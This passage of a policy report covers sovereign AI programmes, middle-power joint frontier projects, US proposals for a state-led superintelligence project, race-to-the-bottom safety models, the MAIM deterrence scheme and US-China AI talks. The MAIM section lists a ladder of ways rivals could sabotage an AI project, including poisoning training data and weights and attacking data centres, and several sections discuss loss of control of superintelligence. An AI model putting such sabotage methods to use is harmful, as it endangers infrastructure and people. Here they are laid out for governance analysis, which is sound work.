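The European Commission objected to the order's scope more than its purpose. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, challenged reporters to find "a more trusted partner than Europe" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). The order came as the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for AI chips and critical minerals.

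The European Commission proposed the largest European plan on 3 June, before the shutdown. It was a package of laws and funding for chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the plan aimed to attract €422 billion in investment over ten years and triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission had not decided who would pay. Only about a tenth of cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European suppliers, called the package "very feeble".

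Other regions had also started early. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, tracks "sovereign AI" projects, which are government-backed efforts to build domestic computing power, models or datasets. Its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 51 new projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, a period that had nearly ended when the order came. The shutdown may have sped up an exit that was already under way, but the published figures end too early to show whether it did.

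### Three national programmes

The United Arab Emirates and Japan are the two biggest spenders. The UAE has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it produced the Falcon family of open-weight models. It accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for a framework agreement with the United States on a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. Abu Dhabi's "sovereign" government cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, but the American company Oracle provides it, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*.

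Britain has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Capacity rose from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS within a year (one exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second). Another £500 million is for domestic AI companies, and a £1.1 billion hardware plan includes a £750 million supercomputer. A consortium of British firms is building an open-weight national model, due in late 2026, on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which draws about 5 megawatts. A single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Britain's official documents do not claim this spending will bring the country level with the frontier.

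In South Korea, a consortium led by SK Telecom, whose access to Mythos American officials reportedly questioned, trained a model from scratch with government grants of undisclosed size. The model, A.X K1, was released in December 2025. It has 519 billion parameters and uses 33 billion of them for each token. The consortium trained it on about ten trillion tokens over 73 days, using between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, one-fiftieth of the threshold in the abandoned American control on model weights.

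Other countries have set narrower goals. India has 11 projects, more than any other country, and uses models such as Sarvam to support Indian languages in health and education. Japan is developing some domestic models and computing power as a fallback while remaining in global supply chains. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the cases of India and the Emirates that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations.

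The ten largest spenders account for about 90 per cent of disclosed investment across the 184 projects in the CNAS index, though the totals combine announced spending with money already spent. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a named foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. So about half of these projects, which are meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

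### What sovereignty costs at each layer

*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) distinguishes strong sovereignty, in which every input is domestic, from weak sovereignty, in which trusted allies control some inputs. The June order undermined weak sovereignty because the supplier that failed was an ally. How much a state can do about this varies by layer. The costs below are Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates.

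| Layer | Cost | What the state gains | What it still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data and law** | Modest, mostly for lawyers and institutions | Control of sensitive data and the right to audit AI systems | Models and chips |
| **Running models at home** | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A model that no foreign government can withdraw | Chips, and usually the weights |
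| **Adapting open weights** | Under $10 million per model | Better performance in local languages and special fields | New open releases |
| **Training at the frontier** | $3 billion to $5 billion for one cluster of 100,000 chips | Abilities equal to the leaders' | Chips and experienced researchers |

Running a model domestically is probably the best value. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to serve its open-weight model Kimi K3. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $1.9 million, which a single ministry could afford, though serving a whole country would take many such systems. CNAS rightly objects that national data centres only move a country's dependence from American cloud services to American chips, but dependence on chips is less urgent. Installed chips keep working if Washington stops selling more, whereas a country can lose access to a closed model the same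 day.

Projects that adapt existing models depend on other developers continuing to publish them. Of the 25 model projects that disclose their base model, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Alibaba's Qwen.

Almost no one can afford to train a frontier model because the cost keeps compounding. But better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability roughly every eight months, so a determined state can always build something like last year's model. About two-thirds of the national models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, but they can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model well behind the frontier, and it translated confidential documents better than one of Meta's models.

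An older model can help with cyber defence by sorting through logs, reviewing code and ranking repairs by urgency, but it offers less protection against an attacker with a newer model.

### Woodward and Rogoyski's six measures

Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to combine six measures instead of trying to match frontier developers. Governments would negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria for any restriction, prior consultation and exemptions for allies. They would run sensitive public work on computers inside the country. They would also store open-weight models locally as a fallback and regularly practise switching to them. Small states would pool resources, as India and the United Arab Emirates did with a supercomputer in India that has Emirati money and American chips. The last two measures are to train people who can test and adapt models and to strengthen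 basic cyber security, since most successful intrusions still exploit old weaknesses such as default passwords.

The guarantees are the weakest part, because a government that fears an imminent attack may ignore them. The fallback could also fail if the United States restricted Chinese open-weight models, as some of its officials want. A country that accesses those models through American cloud companies could then lose both its main supplier and its backup, which is the reason for the advice to store the weights domestically.

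### A joint project of "bridge powers"

Abecassis and colleagues think middle powers can do better by building frontier models together. Their memo, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has 29 authors, including the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It defines "bridge powers" as countries with significant talent, data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. It does not list these countries, but its examples of hardware are mostly European, and its authors work mainly in Europe and Canada.

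The case for pooling rests on how the costs fall. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. Training is a large fixed cost that stays the same however many countries share the result. The memo projects that cost by compounding. A leading training run cost about $480 million in 2025, and at growth of 2.4 times a year it would reach

$0.48 billion × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion in 2028.

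By the same method, the cost of a leading cluster grows 1.9 times a year, from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. The results are very sensitive to the growth rate. At the 3.5 times a year that Woodward and Rogoyski report for the period since 2020, the 2028 training run would cost about $21 billion. According to the memo's own notes, the method is unreliable, and Anthropic's chief executive had expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion as early as 2026. A laboratory may also need several large runs a year.

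The memo argues that the resources for a joint project exist. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and a well-funded project with a public purpose might bring some of them home. Members would share costs and licences, as countries do at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and would concentrate the work at a few sites. The project could focus on new methods and reliability instead of matching American spending.

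Each of these claims is open to challenge. Five gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would together have slightly fewer chips than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, a single site with about 550,000. The figure of 87 researchers includes people who left their home countries long ago and may not want to return. Funding is also in doubt. European governments signed about $3.7 billion in AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Governments would also have to agree, faster than international projects usually do, on sites, military uses and who may see the weights.

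The hardest objection to answer is that the United States could refuse to license chips to a project meant to escape American control. According to the memo's own notes, computing power "in practice" means American chips. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology regulation, doubts the goal itself. She told Fortune that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models, and asked whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race.

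The memo replies to part of this by arguing that even a project that fell short would leave its members with data centres, datasets and trained people. That is a good argument for pooling resources, but it supports a cheaper regional programme almost as well as a frontier one.

### Why Europe built Galileo

Europe has hedged against an ally's monopoly before. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, so that ordinary users could locate themselves only to within about 100 metres. It stopped in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though no European ally had suffered a targeted cut-off and the United States had good reason to keep its allies' aircraft and ships on course. Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions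 of dollars.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of denial was enough to motivate Galileo, because no assurance is ever fully credible. An ally cannot bind a later government in an unforeseen war. Fear of a cut-off was not the only motive, since Galileo also promised contracts for European industry and a system under civilian control. That fear is better founded with AI, because the cut-off has already happened.

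Galileo gives less reason to think that hedging in AI can succeed. EU governments released the main development money in 2002, and the first services began in 2016. The delay was tolerable because a navigation signal accurate to a few metres was as useful in 2016 as in 2002. By contrast, the bridge-power memo forecasts that the cost of a leading training run will rise about fourteenfold in three years. Europe could also build the satellites itself, but it cannot yet make frontier chips.

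### Whether hedging spreads dangerous capabilities

So far, sovereign AI programmes have mostly duplicated abilities that anyone could already get. Nearly 60 per cent of the projects in the CNAS index are infrastructure, and the national models are much weaker than Kimi K3, which is free to download. A criminal could use a better Chinese model for anything that A.X K1's open weights make possible. Refusing to help allies build such systems would therefore do little for security.

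The programmes could still contribute to proliferation indirectly. They create customers for Chinese open-weight models, which gives Chinese developers a reason to keep publishing them, and they train people who could later work on more powerful systems. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* warns that broad or unpredictable American restrictions may push allies to build their own capacity or move closer to China.

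A successful bridge-power project would create another holder of frontier hacking abilities. Several governments would be entitled to use them, and the weights could be stolen from more places. Abecassis and colleagues see a benefit in how hard it would be for members with different interests to withhold the technology from others, but this would trouble anyone worried about proliferation. The project's defenders can answer that a public institution would be more careful than companies racing each other, but its members would have to agree on strict security before the first large training run, when they would be in the greatest hurry.

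### Leverage or fragmentation

Galileo did give Europe some leverage. American officials opposed it at first, partly because one of its planned signals would have overlapped with a new military GPS signal. In 2004, twelve years before Galileo offered any service, the two sides agreed to make their civilian signals compatible and to separate their military signals, so that either side could jam the other's military signal in a war zone without losing its own. The United States negotiated because Galileo was a credible rival, and the agreement dealt with the security problem Galileo would have created.

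Some middle powers have leverage without building any models. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return for reliable supply. But Farrell and Newman's logic applies to them too, since threatening to cut off the United States would give it a reason to find other suppliers.

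Frazier argues, to the contrary, that as more governments treat AI as a matter of national security, they direct money and talent into closed military programmes and cooperate less, which produces the hostile competition they feared. Separate bargaining tends to have the same effect. The Emirates negotiated their own terms with Washington, while European governments still disagree about how much to spend on independence. After the shutdown, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. A group of that size could bargain over access more effectively than its members separately.

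The number of new frontier developers matters more to an agreement limiting frontier AI than the number of sovereign programmes, because today's national models are too weak for such a treaty to need their makers' signatures. A joint frontier project would add only one party to the talks, whereas separate national projects would each add a party that could refuse. A joint project might also be easier to inspect, because its members would already have had to open it to one another. The 2004 agreement suggests that middle powers could win better terms of access from the United States. But it was between allies who wanted both systems to work, so it gives little reason to think middle powers could bring the United States and China to accept limits on their own models.

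## Proposals for a state-led superintelligence project, and the threat of sabotage

Several American proposals would merge existing frontier developers into one project under government direction, whereas the bridge-power project would add another developer. The merged project would aim to build superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Such a merger would be at or near the top of the ladder of appropriation. No government has yet carried one out, so the debate relies on forecasts, game theory and comparisons with nuclear weapons.

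### The case for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state-led project in 2024, in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less "voluntarily" into a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies, without the need for literal nationalization. The laboratories would work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

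Aschenbrenner puts most weight on security. He argues that no private company can protect its weights from a determined state, so China could copy a finished superintelligence. Stopping this would take strict vetting of staff, constant monitoring and guarded data centres, which he thinks only a government can provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, asserting that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but there is other evidence that security was weak. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of protection for model weights. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University, no company in 2024 had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not a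 state.

A protected lead would also allow more time for safety work. A single project could delay its next training run by a few months to investigate a worrying test result, which competing companies cannot easily do. Aschenbrenner also objects to a chief executive commanding what he expects to be the most powerful military technology. He would rather rely on courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders, though he says he is not confident that a government project would be competent.

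The project would also give other countries one party to negotiate with. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against countries that give up their own projects, an offer he models on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In his account, though, the United States makes this offer while securing a clear lead over China, so rivals would have to trust the side that is ahead, as they would have under the Baruch Plan.

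The idea reached Congress in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made funding a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its first recommendation. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, approved the report. It proposed multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating" for the goods they need. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others, under the priority system that the Defense Production Act supports. The commission was therefore proposing generous procurement from companies that would remain privately owned.

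### Including allies

Belfield would share the project with American allies and run it as a partnership with companies. He ranks the three kinds of project he considers realistic on seven qualities, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | Private companies | One national project | American-led allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
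| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are one researcher's judgements, but the researcher rates separately several qualities that supporters of a national project tend to assume come together. The national project ranks best only on security. It ranks below even private companies on avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, because rivals would fear it more and it would give one government so much power.

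Allies would share the project's cost and contribute chipmaking machines, chips, researchers and electricity. They would also make a surprise American attack less likely, since a president would struggle to plan one without their noticing. The partners would need to tell one another when a large training run was starting and what tests had found, and they could share some of this information with China to reassure it.

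The partnership would begin by ordering the next generation of chips in advance and training one model as a pilot. If that went well, chipmakers would sell their newest products to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it. Companies outside the partnership could keep building smaller models, but they would lose the means to compete at the frontier, even though no law would forbid it.

Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions and only consult its allies, who might not accept those terms. Security rules might require staff to work in windowless rooms without their own phones, and might exclude foreign citizens or anyone with close relatives in a rival country. He expects such rules to slow research and drive people away. Secrecy can also mislead the governments that impose it, as it did when American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more bombers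 and missiles than the United States.

### The Genesis Mission

The closest existing programme in name is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy (2025), which leads it, aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The mission had 297 projects by the end of its first round of awards, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

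The mission involves most of the companies that a merged project would need. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to its consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). The government's own awards are much smaller. The larger research grants announced in October came to $159 million (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*), about a third of what one leading training run cost in 2025.

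Darío Gil, the mission's director, has spent months asking Congress for more money (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He has also denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). A government racing to build superintelligence would probably not leave its main project short of funds.

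The department describes the awards as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", but the mission mainly applies AI to research problems. The companies remain separate and still sell competing models. On the ladder of appropriation, Genesis combines persuasion with ordinary research funding. It gives American scientists better tools without keeping frontier models from anyone else.

### How competition affects safety

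Supporters of a merger expect it to reduce the pressure to cut corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of that pressure.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

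Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

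s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With four teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 2/4, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With two teams, s = 2/2 and the risk disappears.

The results change when teams learn more. The figures below again use μ = 2 and e = 1.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
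| **Four teams** | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by e. If its lead is 0.3 and e is 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent.

Merging teams usually reduces the risk in the model, and a single team would have no reason to cut corners. But merging can increase the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five, because a group of five is more likely to include a team skilled enough to win safely.

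Merging companies into national projects could also increase enmity. If four companies with an enmity of 0.5 become two national projects with an enmity of 1, while μ stays at 2 and all capabilities are public, the risk rises slightly, from 39 to 42 per cent. Whether nationalization makes the race safer therefore depends on how much more the two governments fear each other's success than the companies did.

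The model assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome and that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, a single careful project could still fail. The model also leaves out theft, sabotage and agreements. These omissions matter most for the finding about information, because teams that can see each other's progress could also check whether everyone had slowed down. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

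### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the two premises of the case for racing to build superintelligence, but argues that they are reasons not to race. The first premise is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed states. The second is that governments are rational and understand this.

If both are true, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival and have reason to stop it before it succeeded. China or Russia might hack data centres or attack them with conventional weapons, betting that any war would stay limited. The United States might avoid this if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would have no one to race. It could try to hide the project, but the construction and electricity use would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals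 might hold back because they expected to win themselves, in which case the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety. Better security would not solve the problem, because a rival that could not steal the work would have more reason to attack the project.

This argument shows that a project would be dangerous, but not that an attack would be likely. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, and it considered crippling China's in the early 1960s but did not. Superintelligence might be a stronger reason to attack, since it could neutralise a country's nuclear deterrent, which a rival's first bomb does not do. But leaders would have to risk war with a nuclear power based on a forecast about software.

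Katzke and Futerman next argue that racing makes loss of control more likely. An AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to catch up, and that would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. An AI able to defeat the world's armies would also endanger its owner. Aschenbrenner agrees that the period would be perilous, so he wants the United States to be far enough ahead that it can slow down without losing its lead. This plan works if the lead is a year, but much less well if it is a few weeks.

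A state-led project could also be dangerous at home, because whoever controlled a technology that could defeat foreign armies could use it against Congress, the courts or the voters. Aschenbrenner uses the same danger to argue against private control, but he disagrees with Katzke and Futerman about whether existing checks on the government would survive. Katzke and Futerman doubt it, because a race requires speed and secrecy. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders, noting that Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project. Confirmation would give senators a check on appointments, but they would still need to know what the project was doing.

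Katzke and Futerman conclude that rival states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate this with payoffs for each choice. (Their table has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round for their argument, which needs the values below.)

| One state's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

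Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. On these numbers, two governments could keep an agreement even with poor means of checking on each other.

The conclusion depends heavily on the value of 2 that a state expects from racing alone. If it were 9, each government would have to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other would not race. If it were 11, racing would be better whatever the rival did, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's hope that an American victory would protect democracy will choose a high number. Katzke and Futerman choose a low one because they expect even the winner to face war, loss of control or dictatorship. The premises of racing favour agreement only if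 those dangers are large enough to make winning worth less than an agreement.

They also think such an agreement would be easier to verify than most AI agreements. A superintelligence project would need exceptionally large data centres, and nobody would yet have built its product into the economy, so the project could fall outside Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. But commercial developers also use very large data centres to train general-purpose models, and any of those training runs might be a step towards superintelligence. An agreement that covered only government projects would not stop companies from racing to build superintelligence.

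### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes relying on the threat of attack. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side knows that an attack would bring its own ruin.

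Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project. They have a reason to act whether they expect it to succeed or to go out of control. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses:

- **Espionage.** Agents hack staff phones and workplace messages to learn what the project is doing.
- **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers quietly spoil training data, weights or chips, so that the finished model performs badly.
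- **Open cyberattack.** Hackers shut down cooling systems or power plants.
- **Physical attack.** Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres.
- **Wider hostilities.** The rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary because the cheaper methods would work. They also think defending a project would be impractical. Building a data centre underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still reach it. They believe an American Manhattan Project for AI would typically end in extreme escalation. They add that many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, which would be hard to reconcile with the strict vetting Aschenbrenner wants.

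They argue that this stand-off already exists but that governments need to maintain it. They propose that each side say how it would respond to a threatening project, build its data centres away from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The threat of sabotage would also give states a reason to accept inspections, which could show that a site was serving only ordinary customers.

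Deterrence does not work on terrorists, so the great powers would jointly deny them the technology. They would track advanced chips from factory to data centre, and could require chips to report their location or stop working if moved to a forbidden country. They would also keep a model's weights secret if it had advanced hacking or virology skills. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect weights against well-financed terrorist groups, but do not recommend the much stricter security needed to stop the most capable states. This is consistent with their plan, which requires rivals to be able to monitor and sabotage each other's projects.

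They intend the stand-off to be temporary. Once relations improved, the powers could develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision and share the benefits.

### Whether sabotage would deter

Deterrence requires rivals to notice a bid for dominance in time. Satellites can find a new data centre, but they cannot show whether it is serving customers or running AI systems that design their own successors. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI companies are easy to spy on, and that a single unknown flaw in a phone or messaging program may be enough to gain access. They also suggest using AI inspectors, an idea they call speculative, to examine code on site and report only whether it broke the rules. Published models are already difficult to compare, as the disagreements over how far China lags show, and judging a secret model from stolen messages would be harder.

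The red lines are also vague. AI progress is gradual, which makes a crossed line harder to recognise than a nuclear missile launch, and the ladder ranks responses without specifying what would trigger each one. Fully automated AI research is the clearest candidate for a red line, because Hendrycks and colleagues see it as the most likely path to both dominance and disaster. Yet companies are likely to automate their research step by step. The paper acknowledges that defining thresholds is a "wicked" problem with no final solution. It also says a state can expect an attack if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk, so the most easily alarmed government would in effect set the threshold.

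Sabotage might also fail. A developer can keep copies of its weights in several places and restart a damaged training run. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent, damaged Iranian centrifuges but did not end Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that delay is often enough, since a rival can sabotage the project again. This is plausible when a project needs one very large site for many months, but less so if better methods let developers train across smaller, scattered sites.

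Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war because the victim may blame an ordinary bug, but a victim who does not know about the attack has no reason to change its plans. An open attack sends a clearer message but invites retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that each side's readiness to attack should be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited strike for the start of a larger war. The victim would still have to believe that the attacker planned to stop after that strike.

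Nuclear deterrence lets states wait, because each can retaliate after an attack. A state relying on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has to act before its rival succeeds, since afterwards it may be too late. Waiting for better evidence is therefore dangerous, and a false alarm could lead to an attack on a harmless project. Inspections would reduce that danger, so MAIM depends more on cooperation than its reliance on threats suggests.

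### What the events of 2025 and 2026 suggest

The four positions lead to different expectations about diffusion and diplomacy.

| Position | Spread of frontier capabilities | Agreement between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Single American project** | Slower, because weights and research stay in guarded sites | Other countries accept American terms once the United States is clearly ahead |
| **Allied project** | Allies share access and rivals do not | Easier, because the partners can show rivals evidence of what they are doing |
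| **Manhattan Trap** | Rivals steal the work, or attack if they cannot | Possible, because even a state that wins the race may lose by it |
| **MAIM** | Several major states keep similar capabilities, but terrorists do not get them | Threats come first and encourage inspections later |

Aschenbrenner forecast a government project for 2027 or 2028, so it is not yet due. As he predicted, officials have gained influence through nominally voluntary arrangements, such as the review of new models. But the developers still compete with each other, and the Pentagon has excluded one of them instead of absorbing it.

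The security argument for a single project looks incomplete because guarding the weights more closely would stop neither distillation nor China's own research. The project could prevent distillation by refusing to sell access, but it would then lose the revenue that now helps pay for frontier training. Within about five months, Zhipu reportedly matched Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits, which also suggests that a lead might be too short to spend much of it on safety.

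American policy has moved away from an allied project. The first order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made no exception for allies. Belfield had warned that allies who felt excluded might pool their resources without the United States. The bridge-power proposal is a plan to do that, though no government has funded it yet.

The Manhattan Trap and MAIM assume that governments expect superintelligence to be decisive, which is hard to reconcile with how the United States and China behave. In 2026 the United States was willing to sell Chinese companies enough H200 chips to train very large models, and China rejected most of them. If both governments believed the first superintelligence would decide their survival, they probably would not have treated the chip sales as an ordinary trade dispute. Their leaders may not believe this, or may think superintelligence is too far away to affect current sales.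 In either case, the fear that is supposed to drive them to sabotage or agreement is still weak.

The two governments have competed in public through licences, travel advice and export lists, all far short of the most severe steps on MAIM's escalation ladder. That restraint could mean that deterrence is working, but it could equally mean that nobody has made a bid worth stopping, or that any sabotage has stayed secret. The part of the plan aimed at terrorists is easier to judge, because it requires Washington and Beijing to keep the weights of dangerous models out of circulation. So far China has allowed its companies to publish models with serious hacking ability, and the American review framework exempts open models after release.

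## What governments have agreed on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have reached a few understandings on AI, none of them a treaty, while tightening their controls on each other. Each government published its own account of the meetings between their leaders or officials, and the wording of those accounts is most of the evidence for what they agreed.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

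The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks ended with very limited consensus and no agreement, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Its article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as climate talks had once done. The American side, led by the White House National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

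Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The United States gave up little by agreeing, because keeping a human in charge of nuclear use had been American policy since 2022. China probably gave up little too, since no leader has an obvious reason to let a machine order a nuclear attack.

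The statement covers only the final decision. Either country can still use AI to read radar and satellite data or to recommend a response, so a president could make the final decision personally but base it on a false alarm from a computer. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and thinks AI may bring some benefits to them. It wants the two countries to look for red lines that both could accept.

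The Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed in January 2025. The Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesman gave no date or agenda.

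Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, focused on creating a channel for reporting AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After the summit, each government published a short paragraph on AI, the American one in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

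| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Status** | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment of" it |
| **Purpose** | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | The same words |
| **Next session** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incidents** | Agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |

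The American and Chinese texts are similar enough that negotiators almost certainly settled most of the wording together. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference probably has no practical effect, though readers could confuse the American term with superintelligence in the usual, narrower sense.

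The difference in dates matters more for judging whether the governments kept to the plan, because a session in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. The phrase "next exchange" also implies an earlier one, presumably the September consultations.

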